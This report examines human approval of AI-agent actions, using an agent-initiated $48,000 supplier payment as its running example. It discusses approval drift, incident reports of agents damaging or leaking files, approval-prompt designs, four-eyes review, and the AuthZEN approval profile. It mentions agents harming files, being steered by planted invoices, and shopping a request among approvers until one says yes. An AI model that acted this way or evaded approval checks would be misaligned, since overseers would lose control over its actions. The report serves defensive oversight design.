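- Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. That counts against reviewers becoming lenient in general, but better agent code would produce the same pattern.
- Among 108 reviewers who saw work from more than one agent, approval rose by similar amounts for Copilot, Codex and Devin, at 9 to 10 percentage points each. One improving agent can't explain that. Several improving together could, and all four of the main agents received updates during the year. Yu and colleagues call this check underpowered.
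- A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did. But experience and date rise together for any one person, and the median reviewer had only 17 reviews with which to separate them.

Yu and colleagues rely most on the finding that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, which suggests less inspection. But good code gives a reviewer less to comment on, so this pattern could also come from better code. The longer wait before a review doesn't show more careful reading, because it includes the time a pull request spends in a queue. Better code could therefore explain much of the shift, perhaps all of it. To find out, someone would have to count the defects that later turned up in approved changes.

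Only some of this carries over to payments. A code reviewer can see the whole change, run tests, leave a comment without deciding, and usually undo a mistake. The finance manager can only approve or reject, may not be able to get the money back, and sees only the evidence that the approval interface shows her. She also gets less practice at saying no. The code reviewers approved only 42% of the time even in the last tenth, but if one payment in 500 is wrong, she could approve everything for months and be right almost every time. The study gives her employer a reason to watch for drift, but its percentages can't be used to predict how fast her attention would fade.

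### What 290 damage reports can show

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing access to files between February 2024 and March 2026, most of them from software projects' issue trackers. Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 pointed out a weakness without showing any damage.

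User review was a contributing cause in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had let actions run without asking for approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. These counts total 111, so at least six reports involved both. Reports could have several causes, and failures of the agent application (218) and the model's mistakes (168) were more common than user review.

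We can't calculate how often human review fails from incident reports, so the 36% obtained by dividing 105 by 290 is not a failure rate. A failure rate would require the number of harmful actions that people had a chance to review, and how many of those they approved. Someone who sees that an agent is about to delete her documents and clicks "no" has no incident to report. Some harm also goes unnoticed, particularly when an agent leaks a password without changing any files. Nor can we use the counts to rank products. Claude Code has 97 reports and Codex has 61, but the totals depend on how many people use each one and how readily they complain.

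The reports do show how review fails. In the 80 cases of automatic approval, nobody looked at the harmful action, so these cases aren't evidence that people review badly when asked. Zhong and colleagues think users turn on automatic approval because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. If so, stricter approval requirements with the same number of prompts would give users more reason to get around them.

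The 31 uninformative prompts are a different problem, because even a careful reader could have missed the danger. In one report, the prompt showed the everyday command `python3 setup.py`, and approving it allowed whatever code the file contained to run. Zhong and colleagues also reproduce a Codex prompt for replacing one word in one file. It shows a dense line of shell script that tests whether the file exists, edits it and searches it for the result. It also includes an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, which would permit the same kind of edit to any file.

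### What current prompts display

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent products as they stood in April 2026. Fifteen ask for approval while the agent is running. The last column of the table illustrates how each style would present the supplier payment.

| What the approver sees | Products | The payment in that style |
|---|---|---|
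| A bare question | ChatGPT Actions, Manus | "Allow this action?" |
| The raw command or call | Claude Code, for shell commands | `pay supplier-311 48000 USD 7702` |
| The command and why it is risky | Gemini CLI, Microsoft Agent Framework | The same line, with "large payment to a new account" |
| The exact change | Claude Code for file edits, Devin for code | "Account ending 4415 becomes 7702" |
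| A plan | Devin | "Match this week's invoices, then pay them" |
| A summary that opens into detail | GitHub Copilot's agent mode, Cursor for administrators | One line, with the invoice and order behind it |

People see the most informative displays least often. Products show exact changes for file edits and plans for whole tasks, but the most frequent prompt, which asks about a single command, tends to show the raw command. A programmer can try to read that, but a finance manager faced with the second row of the table would have to know which account number to expect.

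Products most often reduce interruptions with a button that permanently allows an action. Some let the user authorise a whole session at once or turn prompts off. Others rely on a sandbox, or ask about the plan instead of each step. Wang and colleagues point out that "always allow" only widens what the agent may do. They found only two products that support narrowing it again, OpenClaw and Cursor (through its administrator settings).

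The survey describes what products do, but Wang and colleagues ran no user study to show which displays work. They also argue that people must stay involved because no deployed product relies on a model to check actions against the user's intent. That claim seems to conflict with the automated reviewers that Anthropic and OpenAI had described by April.

### What helps

The evidence for asking less often is reasonably good, though it mostly concerns the number of prompts, not the quality of the answers. Wang and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that sandboxing cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. The difference between 17% and 5% in Anthropic's trial suggests that people notice more when they have answered fewer prompts. But 17% was the rate for testers who were still fresh, so a company that removes every needless prompt still can't assume that its manager will catch most of the problems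 in the remaining ones.

Showing users the effects of an agent's actions is a promising alternative to showing them commands. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. When a program touches a sensitive file, YoloFS asks for permission and names the file, whatever command is involved. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code averaged 0.4 permission prompts per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, with nearly the same success rate. Codex also averaged 0.4 with its ordinary sandbox. A script answered the prompts, so the test couldn't measure whether people made better decisions.

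A second test came closer to measuring judgement, though the reviewer was a model rather than a person. Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. With YoloFS, Claude Code saw a list of changed files after each command, and it noticed and undid the damage in 8 of the 11 tasks. In the other three, it mistook the damage for normal behaviour, which left the user to catch it in the final review. The list therefore contained enough information to expose most of the hidden damage, but the test did not show whether a busy person would read it.

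The supplier payment would send 48,000 dollars to an account the company has never paid before, when all earlier payments went to another one. The manager needs to see this before she approves the payment, because it can't be held for review once the money has left the bank. Someone has to write this explanation from the payment history, and who should do so is part of the dispute over the approval interface.

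Better presentation can make an agent's mistakes harder to spot, a risk that designers could easily overlook. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three summaries of an agent's finished work. Participants spotted wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text that cited its evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the ranking is tentative. Participants who missed an error often said the process had looked reasonable, which is a good reason not to show the manager a tidy account of how the agent matched the invoice.

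The third study tested a new interface built around requirements and assumptions. Participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy barely improved. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people who used the old display. A clear, well-organised prompt may therefore make reviewers more confident in mistaken approvals without making those approvals less common.

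Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the whole plans they review, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so people evidently engage with plans. But plans are easy to change and partly a matter of taste, so many of those rejections may have nothing to do with danger, and Anthropic doesn't say how many harmful plans users caught. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which involving users in planning didn't lead them to trust the agent appropriately.

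A plan also can't include what the agent hasn't found yet. If the manager approves "match this week's invoices, then pay them" on Monday morning, she has approved the forged invoice before anyone has opened it. The company would do better to let the agent finish matching and then show her all the proposed payments together, with the supplier, amount and account for each, and any changed accounts at the top. She would still review everything in one sitting. This is an inference from the studies of plans and displays, none of which tested a payment list.

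Reviewers may also improve if they see their results. The rise from 28% to 51% among Dissanayake and colleagues' participants came after they saw theirs. Yu and colleagues suggest showing reviewers how their approval rates change over time, next to data on later defects, and rechecking long runs of approvals, but they haven't tested either measure.

The company could go further and copy the method of Anthropic's trial by occasionally sending the manager a fake payment request that contains a planted error and cannot move money. She can learn from the errors she misses without any harm being done, and the results would replace the guessed catch rate with a measured one. Twenty requests would give only a rough estimate, since catching ten of them is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%. That is still enough to distinguish a manager who catches half the errors from one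 who, like Anthropic's testers, catches about one in seven.

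## Four-eyes review: requiring a second person

Four-eyes review requires two different people to agree to an action before it takes effect. A single approver can miss errors, and a finance manager who catches half of them still approves the rest. Banks faced this problem long before AI agents existed, and they usually address it by involving a second person. Four-eyes review can guard against both honest mistakes and theft, but a design that works well against one may do little about the other.

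### Separating preparation from payment

In 1995 the British bank Barings collapsed after Nick Leeson, a trader at its Singapore office, ran up losses of more than 800 million pounds. He could hide them because he also ran settlement, the office that should have noticed them. The Basel Committee, an international group of banking supervisors, reported in a 1998 consultation draft, *Framework for the Evaluation of Internal Control Systems*, that poor separation of duties was typically among the main causes of major losses. It warned, for example, against letting one person both approve a payment and make it. The final version, *Framework for Internal Control Systems in Banking Organisations* (1998), is still current guidance. The supervisors were looking back at banks that had lost money, so we can't tell from their finding how many losses separating duties prevents.

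Separation of duties means dividing a process so that no one person controls all of it. In payments, for example, one person prepares a payment and another releases it. The Missouri Office of Administration's *CC Separation of Duties* gives the usual reason, which is that two people are much less likely to collude than one person is to misbehave alone. The same reasoning applies to the people who run the controls. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, a copy of the US government's catalogue of security controls, says that staff who administer access should not also administer audits. At the company with the accounts-payable agent, whoever edits the list of approvers should therefore be unable to edit the approval records.

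The current Basel standards, hosted by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), use "four-eyes principle" for several controls, including segregation of duties, cross-checking and double signatures. A company can have one of these without the others. If a clerk enters payments and the finance manager releases them, their duties are separate, but only the manager signs the release. The single signature hardly matters while the clerk has to read each invoice to enter it, but it matters much more once an agent enters the payments, because the manager is then the only person involved.

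### Whether the agent counts as one of the two

One view is that the agent is the preparer, so a single human checker satisfies the rule. Matching the invoice to a purchase order is real preparatory work, and the finance manager took no part in it. The agent's mistakes may also differ from hers, which makes her check more useful. Adding a second human to every large payment would double the number of prompts, and people review worse when they get more of them. On this view, the company can send the 48,000 dollars as soon as the manager approves.

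The opposing view is that software can't be one of the two people. Separation of duties deters theft because a thief needs an accomplice, who might refuse or report the plan. An agent offers much weaker protection, since anyone who writes its instructions or plants a document in its inbox may be able to steer its half of the work. The US catalogue also describes the two approvers as people. myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization* requires approval from two "authorized individuals", and myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization*, which covers changes to systems, requires two individuals who can judge whether the change is correct and are accountable for it. The company can't hold an agent accountable for a lost 48,000 dollars. On this view, the payment needs the manager and one more person who has examined it. The clerk's instruction to "clear the week's invoices" doesn't make her that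 person, because she had not seen this invoice.

The catalogue's wording can't settle this question because it was written before the question arose. NIST, the US standards agency, plans guidance on applying the catalogue to agents, but its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still lists the agent versions as proposed.

Much of the disagreement comes from counting different things. The following table assumes that the manager reads what she approves.

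| Arrangement | Employees needed for a theft | People who read the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk enters the payment, manager releases it | 2 | 2 |
| Clerk instructs the agent, manager approves | 2 | 1 |
| Manager instructs the agent and approves | 1 | 1 |
| Clerk instructs the agent and checks the invoice, manager approves | 2 | 2 |

Counting the agent as the preparer works reasonably well against theft by staff, as long as the approver didn't give the agent its task. It works less well against mistakes and forged invoices from outside, because only one person has read the invoice. One independent person may be enough for a routine payment to a known account, but the company has good reason to require two people when the supplier's bank details have just changed.

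GitHub, the platform where many programmers review each other's code, in effect treats its coding agent, Copilot, and the person who asks it for a change as one party. If a project requires approvals, GitHub's page *Review output from Copilot* warns users that their approval of a Copilot pull request won't count and that another reviewer must approve it. An earlier version of the page made it clearer that this warning was for the person who had asked Copilot for the change.

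GitHub has since allowed software to be the checker too. Administrators can let an approval by Copilot's reviewer count towards the required number (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The setting is off by default, administrators can restrict it to certain files, and new changes to the code cancel the approval. Neither view above supports this, since both rely on a human checker. Days before this announcement, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests written by Copilot's own agent. If a project required only one approval and Copilot's counted on such a request, the change could be merged without anyone having looked at it, except perhaps the requester.

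### How much a second reviewer catches

Suppose each reviewer misses half of all errors. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss a given error 25% of the time. But a forgery that convinces the finance manager will probably convince her colleague as well, particularly if they look at the same screen. Correlation measures this overlap on a scale where 0 means that the misses are unrelated and 1 means that both people miss exactly the same errors. If each reviewer misses a share m and the correlation is r, then:

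both miss = m² + r × m(1 − m)

The first term is the overlap in misses expected by chance alone, and the second is the extra overlap from whatever the reviewers have in common. With m = 0.5 and a correlation of 0.6, the result is 0.25 + 0.15, or 40%. The second reviewer cuts the miss rate from 50% to 40%, whereas independent reviewers would cut it to 25%.

In the earlier cost model, which uses invented figures, one reviewer leaves an expected loss of $48 on the ordinary payment. Adding a second reviewer whose errors are independent of the first's costs $5 and reduces that loss by $24. If the two reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the reduction is only $9.60, and above a correlation of about 0.8, the second review costs more than it saves.

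In the case with changed bank details, the company would still expect to lose 50 dollars by paying, even with two fully independent reviewers, so refusing would be better. The phone call to the supplier made the payment worthwhile because it provided new evidence, which can help more than having another person review the same evidence.

Adding a second reviewer can increase the share of errors missed. If each person relaxes because someone else is also checking, their individual miss rates might rise from 50% to 65%. With a correlation of 0.6 between their misses, about 56% of errors would then get past both reviewers, compared with 50% for one attentive manager. Two reviewers who were only as good as the testers in Anthropic's trial, who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, would both miss about 75% of those commands even if their misses were independent.

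### Double checks in hospitals

The best measurements of double checking come from nursing, where many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines. *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors* (Douglass, Elder and colleagues, 2018) randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses to single or double checking. Each pair treated a simulated patient, with two planted errors to catch.

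| Planted error | Detected with a single check | Detected with a double check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose for the patient's weight | 9% | 33% |
| Wrong vial | 54% | 100% |

Double checking appeared to help with both errors, but the trial was small. The result for the dose error is compatible with no effect, and two-thirds of the double-checking group still missed it. Catching that error required a calculation, whereas the nurses could spot the wrong vial by reading the label. The manager can similarly spot a changed account number by reading the screen if the approval interface shows the old number beside the new one. Otherwise, she has to know to look up the old number.

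A much larger study found little benefit in ordinary practice. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital and compared their observations with the patients' records to identify errors. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses, and nurses did one for more than 90% of these. But only 36 of the checks, about 1% of the doses that required one, were independent. In nearly all the others, one nurse shared information that could influence the other, such as the answer she expected.

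Where policy required a double check, doses that received one had about the same odds of error as doses that didn't (odds ratio 0.89, 95% interval 0.65 to 1.21). Where the check was optional, doses that nurses chose to double-check had lower odds of error (odds ratio 0.71). That may be because people check more carefully when they have decided to, or because the nurses who chose to check were more careful anyway. Double checks took 6.4 minutes on average.

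The study included too few independent checks to show that they fail. It does show that a rule requiring independent checks can easily produce checks that aren't independent. Independence may be easier to achieve for payments, because the finance manager and a colleague can answer from separate screens without speaking, which busy nurses at a bedside can't easily do. But payment checks may be less reliable in another way. A nurse compares a medicine with a written order that is usually right, while finance reviewers would compare a payment with an invoice that may be forged. The study's percentages shouldn't be applied to finance, but keeping two checks separate is probably difficult there too.

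### Who may approve

The company has to turn "a different person" into a test that software can apply. For the supplier's payment, the test might be:

```
eligible(person, payment):
    person is a named human, not a service account
    person's approval limit >= payment amount
    person did not request the payment
    person did not instruct the agent that proposed it
    person has not already answered this request
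```

The fourth line closes a loophole that agents create. If the agent signs in with its own account, the payment platform records the agent as the requester, so a rule against approving one's own requests no longer excludes the person who gave the instruction. The request has to identify that person, as the `requested_by` field did in the first example. If one agent passes the job to another, it has to pass on that person's identity too.

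Approvers can use agents too, and if a manager lets her assistant program answer her approval requests, no person reviews them. *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), an individual's proposal to the Internet's main standards body, avoids this by defining the approver as a natural person on a register for the item concerned.

The agent also shouldn't choose who reviews its request or be able to try one approver after another. If five managers each independently miss half of all errors, and the agent can send a bad payment to each of them in turn, there is a 97% chance that one will approve it. A rejection should therefore end the request, and a new attempt should show the earlier rejection.

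Someone with the authority to approve a payment may not be able to judge it, so the approver should also know the suppliers. This conflicts somewhat with the US catalogue's advice to rotate approvers to prevent collusion, because a new approver knows less. A company could rotate one of its two reviewers and keep the other.

An approver's fitness can also change during the day. In one of Sato's hypothetical examples, a purchasing manager answers 40 requests, and her time per answer falls from 45 seconds to under 3 seconds. The system then blocks her from approving more and makes her rest for 30 minutes. The rule is untested, and an attacker might exploit it by flooding a careful manager with trivial requests until the system sends the important request to a substitute.

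### Quorums, order and what the second reviewer sees

Some companies ask for a quorum, usually written m-of-n, in which a set number of approvals from a larger group is enough. A two-of-three quorum sounds stricter than a single approver, but it may not be. Suppose each person independently approves half of all bad payments and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones. If all the listed people answer, the results are:

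| Approvals required | Bad payments that go through | Good payments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One of one | 50% | 5% |
| Two of two | 25% | 10% |
| Two of three | 50% | 0.7% |
| Three of three | 12.5% | 14% |

The two-of-three rule lets through as many bad payments as a single reviewer, because it overrides one person's objection. Its strength is that it avoids blocking good payments. The company can restore the lower error rate by making any rejection final and paying only if the first two people to answer both approve. Then 25% of bad payments go through, as with two of two, and the third person only covers absences. How the policy treats a rejection matters more than the number in its name, because careful reviewers' warnings are commonly lost when they are outvoted two to one.

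Approvals can run in sequence or in parallel. A sequence suits reviewers with different jobs, such as a purchasing officer who confirms that the goods arrived and a finance manager who confirms the account. The second reviewer also doesn't have to check requests that the first rejects, although this saves little work when nearly every payment is fine. However, the delays add up. If one person takes two hours and the other five, the supplier waits seven hours if they review in sequence and five if they review in parallel.

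Reviewing in sequence also makes the second reviewer less independent, because the request arrives only if the first reviewer said yes. Parallel review seems the better default when two people are checking for the same errors, since the system can hide each answer until both have responded. The company can still let reviewers share documents and findings while their votes are hidden. If the purchasing officer has learned that the supplier changed banks, for example, the manager needs to know before she decides. If they disagree, the company can have them discuss the payment.

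Two reviewers who read the same persuasive explanation from the agent may also both accept its mistake. AWS recommends giving reviewers the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences. One reviewer could instead decide from the invoice and the payment history, and see the agent's reasoning only afterward. No study cited here has tested that arrangement, but it targets the shared misses that the correlation figure represents. AWS also recommends logging when each reviewer received the request and when they responded. Those times could show whether a colleague regularly approves seconds after the manager does.

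### Absence, delegation and emergencies

If the finance manager goes on holiday, she may delegate her approvals to a deputy. The system then has to apply the eligibility test to the deputy, because he may have requested the payment or already given the other approval. A delegation should have an end date and never give the deputy a higher limit than the manager had.

Escalation handles an approver who doesn't answer. In Sato's design, the system works through an ordered list of people, moving to the next when someone is unreachable, and the agent's changes stay blocked in the meantime. If nobody on the list decides, the system suspends or ends the session. Such a list only provides substitutes for one approver, so a company that wants two approvals needs either two lists or one list with a rule that the same person can't give both. AWS also mentions escalating to management, but a senior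 executive may know less about the supplier than the manager who is away.

If a very small organisation doesn't have two suitable people, the Missouri guidance calls for compensating controls, such as closer auditing and stricter personnel security. A two-person firm could have its outside accountant review all large payments each week. That may deter theft and catch repeated errors, but it won't stop the first bad payment.

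Emergency access, often called break-glass access, lets one person act alone and answer for it afterwards. The US catalogue advises organisations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals when they must respond immediately to protect public or environmental safety. The EU's AI Act has a similar exception, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 35*. Police normally need permission from a judge or an independent authority before using live facial recognition in public places, but they can proceed without it in cases so urgent that they cannot get it beforehand. They must then request permission within 24 hours, and if it is refused, they must stop and delete the data.

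Later review works there because the police can still stop the search and delete the results. It works much less well for the 48,000 dollar payment, because the money may be gone by the next morning. Forged invoices are also often marked urgent, so "the supplier needs this today" is a poor reason to skip the second approver. The company could limit emergency access to reversible steps, such as the temporary account freeze, and let only named people use it, never the agent. Each use should immediately notify someone else and trigger a review by a person who wasn't involved.

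### A legal requirement for two people

The EU's AI Act also has a four-eyes rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a database of suspects. Under Article 14(5), quoted in Blue Note Logic's *Human oversight*, the organisation using the system may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The European Commission's *Recital 17* defines these systems as ones that identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance. It excludes systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, so the rule wouldn't apply to a finance manager who approves a payment with her fingerprint.

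The rule doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law moved the date for this group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). The rule also has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where the two-person requirement is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. Remote identification is especially likely to be used in those areas, so the exception could remove much of the rule's practical effect.

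Article 14(5) clearly supports the view that software can't be one of the two reviewers, since the system makes the match and two people must still confirm it. But recital 73 of the Act allows one of them to be the person operating the system. By analogy, the clerk who set the agent to work could count as one of the two reviewers of the supplier's payment, provided she opened the invoice and checked the account herself. The recital also lets automatic logs serve as a sufficient record of the separate verifications. Such a log can prove that two people confirmed a match, but not whether the second person looked at the faces or just trusted the first.

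## Running the policy again after approval

Suppose every approver the company requires has agreed to the $48,000 payment. The software can then either send the saved payment immediately or submit it to the policy decision point again. Designers disagree about which is better.

### Resuming a saved action or deciding again

To resume a saved action, the program stores the complete tool call, including the supplier, amount and bank account, when it pauses. After approval, it loads the stored call and continues from the next step. Amazon's workflow service, which pauses until an approval application returns a token, supports this pattern. The UT Austin design with 15-minute approvals also works this way, but it first checks that nothing relevant has changed.

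The stored call can't change while it waits. If the application instead asked the language model to propose the payment again, the model might take the account number from a newer, forged email, and the company would pay an account the manager never saw. Resuming the stored call also depends on fewer components, so the payment goes out even if the policy decision point is down, and nobody has to tell the manager that software blocked a payment she had just approved.

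The stored call reflects only what the company knew when the agent paused. Suppose the manager approves the payment at 14:20, the compliance team puts the supplier on hold at 15:00, and the program resumes at 16:00. The money still goes out, though the manager never chose to overrule the hold. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap, because the system checks a condition at one moment and relies on it later. McGuinness considers it the dominant failure in ticket-based access but gives no figures for how often it happens.

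Running the policy again will detect the hold if the decision point has access to it. If the compliance team keeps its holds in a spreadsheet that isn't connected to the policy system, the second decision will be the same as the first. The second query adds little delay because, as McGuinness points out, it runs only once per escalation, on a component already in the request's path. A more noticeable drawback is that some actions will be blocked even though the manager approved them.

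To keep the exact parameters and apply current policy, the company can store the payment call and submit it to the decision point again after approval. This seems the better design for payments because it guards against both a changed proposal and a new hold. A hold could still be placed in the short gap between the second decision and the transfer, so the payment platform should also check for holds when it pays.

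### The AuthZEN profile, step by step

The most detailed specification of the second design is the AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile (ARAP). AuthZEN is the OpenID Foundation's authorization working group. The foundation abbreviated the profile's name as AARP in its June announcement, but the draft and Olivier, who co-chairs the group, use ARAP.

ARAP is still at Draft 1. The field names below come from the June 2026 text. In *Not every authorization decision is allow or deny*, a post for Cerbos, Baran (2026) dates Draft 1 to 27 July and reports that nothing implements it yet. Olivier co-founded Cerbos, which makes a policy engine. The post's outline of the July draft matches the June text, but details may still change. McGuinness's essay uses different names for two of the fields.

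The process starts when the enforcement point asks about the payment and the decision point refuses it:

```json
{
  "decision": false,
  "context": {
    "evaluation_id": "eval-901",
    "reason": "approval_required",
    "access_request": {
      "endpoint": "https://approvals.example.com/requests",
      "expires_at": "2026-10-05T09:10:00Z"
    }
  }
}
```

Only the `access_request` object makes this denial requestable. The `expires_at` field sets the deadline for requesting approval, which is ten minutes after the denial in the draft's examples. The manager can take longer than that to answer.

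McGuinness distinguishes a requestable denial from one caused by missing information. If the enforcement point had left out the supplier's account, it could add the account and resubmit the request. But it can't supply the manager's approval, because she hasn't given it yet.

Next, the enforcement point submits an access request to the approval system:

```json
{
  "subject":  { "type": "agent", "id": "accounts-payable-agent" },
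  "action":   { "name": "pay",
                "properties": { "amount": 48000, "currency": "USD" } },
  "resource": { "type": "supplier", "id": "supplier-311",
                "properties": { "account_ending": "7702" } },
  "context":  { "requested_by": "clerk@example.com" },
  "denial":   { "evaluation_id": "eval-901",
                "expires_at": "2026-10-05T09:10:00Z" }
}
```

The `denial` object ties the submission to the earlier refusal. Without it, a faulty or hostile program could ask the manager to approve a payment that policy had ruled out completely. The approval system looks up `eval-901` in the decision point's records and checks that the submission has the same subject, action and resource as the refused request. If it can't access those records, the decision point can include a signed `binding_token` in the denial, and the approval system verifies the signature instead.

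The approval system may also require a form, such as one asking for the business reason for the payment. If an automated program doesn't have the answer, the draft forbids it to make one up. The program must get the answer from someone who has it or abandon the request. This rule is particularly useful with language models, which can easily write a plausible reason for almost any payment.

The approval system replies with a task handle containing an identifier for the request, its current status, and a web address where the enforcement point can check for updates. The enforcement point can check every few seconds at first and then less often, down to once a minute, or it can ask for a notification. If a network fault makes it submit the same request twice, both submissions carry the same key, so the approval system returns the original task and the manager gets only one prompt.

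The status starts as `pending` and changes once, to one of the following:

| Final status | What happened to the request |
|---|---|
| `approved` | The approval process agreed, and policy has still to decide |
| `denied` | The approver said no |
| `expired` | Nobody completed the request in time |
| `cancelled` | Someone withdrew it, for instance because the invoice was a duplicate |
| `failed` | A system error stopped it |
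| `partial` | The items in a batch had different outcomes |

The last status would apply if the company sent the manager a whole week's payments together. If she approves eleven and rejects one, the enforcement point must read the result for each payment and request a separate decision from the decision point for each approved one. Enforcement points must treat any unrecognised status as not approved.

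ARAP lets a person, a fixed rule, a risk score or another language model complete an approval task, so an `approved` status doesn't prove that a person looked at the payment. A company that wants a human decision must require one in its own approval system.

When the manager approves at 14:20, the finished task contains an approval object. The enforcement point copies this object unchanged into `context.approval` and asks its original question again:

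```json
{
  "subject":  { "type": "agent", "id": "accounts-payable-agent" },
  "action":   { "name": "pay",
                "properties": { "amount": 48000, "currency": "USD" } },
  "resource": { "type": "supplier", "id": "supplier-311",
                "properties": { "account_ending": "7702" } },
  "context":  {
    "requested_by": "clerk@example.com",
    "approval": {
      "id": "approval-73",
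      "approved_at": "2026-10-05T14:20:00Z",
      "approved_until": "2026-10-05T18:20:00Z"
    }
  }
}
```

The company's policy could use the approval like this:

```
allow the payment if
    the supplier is not on hold or under sanctions
    and (the amount is at most 10,000
         or a valid approval covers this payment)
```

The approval satisfies only the last line. If the supplier is also clear, the decision point returns `"decision": true` and the enforcement point lets the payment through.

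### When the second answer is no

If the second decision is a denial, the decision point should also tell the enforcement point what to do next. For a supplier on hold, the answer would be:

```json
{
  "decision": false,
  "context": { "reason": "policy_denied", "next_action": "none" }
}
```

ARAP defines five reasons and recommends a next action for each.

| What changed | `reason` | `next_action` |
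|---|---|---|
| Compliance put the supplier on hold | `policy_denied` | `none` |
| The amount rose to 49,500 dollars | `out_of_scope` | `request` |
| The program resumed at 19:00, after the approval lapsed | `approval_expired` | `request` |
| Another system hasn't yet recorded the access that the approval granted | `grant_pending` | `retry` |
| The decision point can't verify the approval | `approval_unverifiable` | `none` |

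When the supplier is on hold, the enforcement point should stop, because asking the manager again wouldn't lift the hold. Her approval remains valid until 18:20 unless someone revokes it, so if compliance lifts the hold at 17:00, a new evaluation could still use it. The company may prefer to revoke the approval automatically, since she might have answered differently if she had known about the investigation.

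How the company reports the hold on the supplier can change the reason the decision point returns. Under the default approval scope, the decision point compares the complete subject, action and resource, including their properties, with the ones the manager approved. If the enforcement point reports `"status": "active"` as a property of the supplier and later reports `"status": "on_hold"`, the resource no longer matches. The decision point could then return `out_of_scope` and prompt another request to the manager, although the hold is the actual obstacle. It would be safer for the decision point to look up the supplier's status itself.

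A new amount requires a new approval. The enforcement point needs a new requestable denial for 49,500 dollars before it can submit another approval request, and the manager should then see the new figure. Under the default scope, a corrected invoice for 47,500 dollars would also need a new approval, even though the amount is lower. The company could record a wider scope, such as any amount up to 48,000 dollars, but ARAP has no general language for describing such scopes, so products from different vendors may interpret them differently. Even a change of format can cause a mismatch, because the number `48000` doesn't equal the text `"48000"`.

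The lapsed approval also leads to a new request. The draft suggests allowing about 30 seconds for differences between computers' clocks, but the program is 40 minutes late. `approval_expired` also covers revoked approvals, so if the manager withdraws her approval at 15:00 because she has become suspicious, an enforcement point that follows the recommended action will ask her to approve the payment again. The approval system should show her the withdrawal or prevent a new request until someone has investigated.

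The other two reasons are less likely to apply to this payment. `grant_pending` suits approvals that change another system, such as one that adds an employee to a group. The answer can include how many seconds to wait before trying again. `approval_unverifiable` could mean a configuration error or a forged approval, so someone should find out which.

### Fields that the approval doesn't protect

The amount in the example is protected from later changes because it is part of the action. The base standard (OpenID Foundation, 2026) lets an action's `properties` hold its parameters, such as the two-week period of a loan extension. Under ARAP's default scope, these properties must match in the new evaluation.

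The `context` object works differently. Its fields have to match only if the decision point has marked them as relevant to authorization. Suppose a developer sends the amount this way, and nobody marks the field:

```json
{
  "action":  { "name": "pay" },
  "context": { "amount": 48000 }
}
```

The manager approves a payment of 48,000 dollars, but the later request has `"amount": 480000`. The approval still applies because the subject, action and resource all match. It also satisfies the company's rule, which requires an approval for any amount above 10,000 dollars. The decision point can therefore allow a payment ten times the size of the one the manager approved and still follow the profile's matching rule.

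Binding every context field would make every approval useless, because some fields, such as the time of the request, will always be different in the second evaluation. But leaving context fields unbound by default is risky for payments, because a developer who forgets to mark the amount gets no error message. The company should put the amount, currency and destination account in the action or resource. If it has to keep any of them in the context, the decision point must mark that field in a form that the enforcement point can't alter, such as the `binding_context_members` list in a signed binding token.

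Binding protects only the values in the request. The example gives only the last four digits of the supplier's account number, so a different account ending in 7702 would also match. A real payment request should include the full account number.

### One approval, two payments

The approval remains valid until 18:20, even after the company has paid the supplier. If the enforcement point sends the same evaluation again at 16:30, the supplier, amount and account all match, and the decision point can return true again. The agent might repeat the request because it lost the platform's reply, or because the supplier sent the invoice twice. The company would then have paid 96,000 dollars on an approval for 48,000.

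ARAP permits this reuse by design. McGuinness intended it partly for agents that discover and request many small permissions, too many for a person to approve one by one. In one of the draft's examples, an agent working on a renewal report wants to search a customer database. The agent's owner approves, and for the next seven days the agent can use that whole class of database tools without asking again. Reuse saves the approver's attention, and searching twice does little harm, but paying twice could do more harm.

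Baran argues for a narrower rule in which each approval covers only the request that prompted it and the decision point can distinguish the approval's first use from a replay. Baran says that if an enforcement point keeps an approval and replays it, the expiry and the fresh evaluation both become meaningless. That is too strong for ARAP, because the decision point still checks the expiry and current policy each time it receives the approval. But the objection holds for payments, because neither check shows that the company has already paid.

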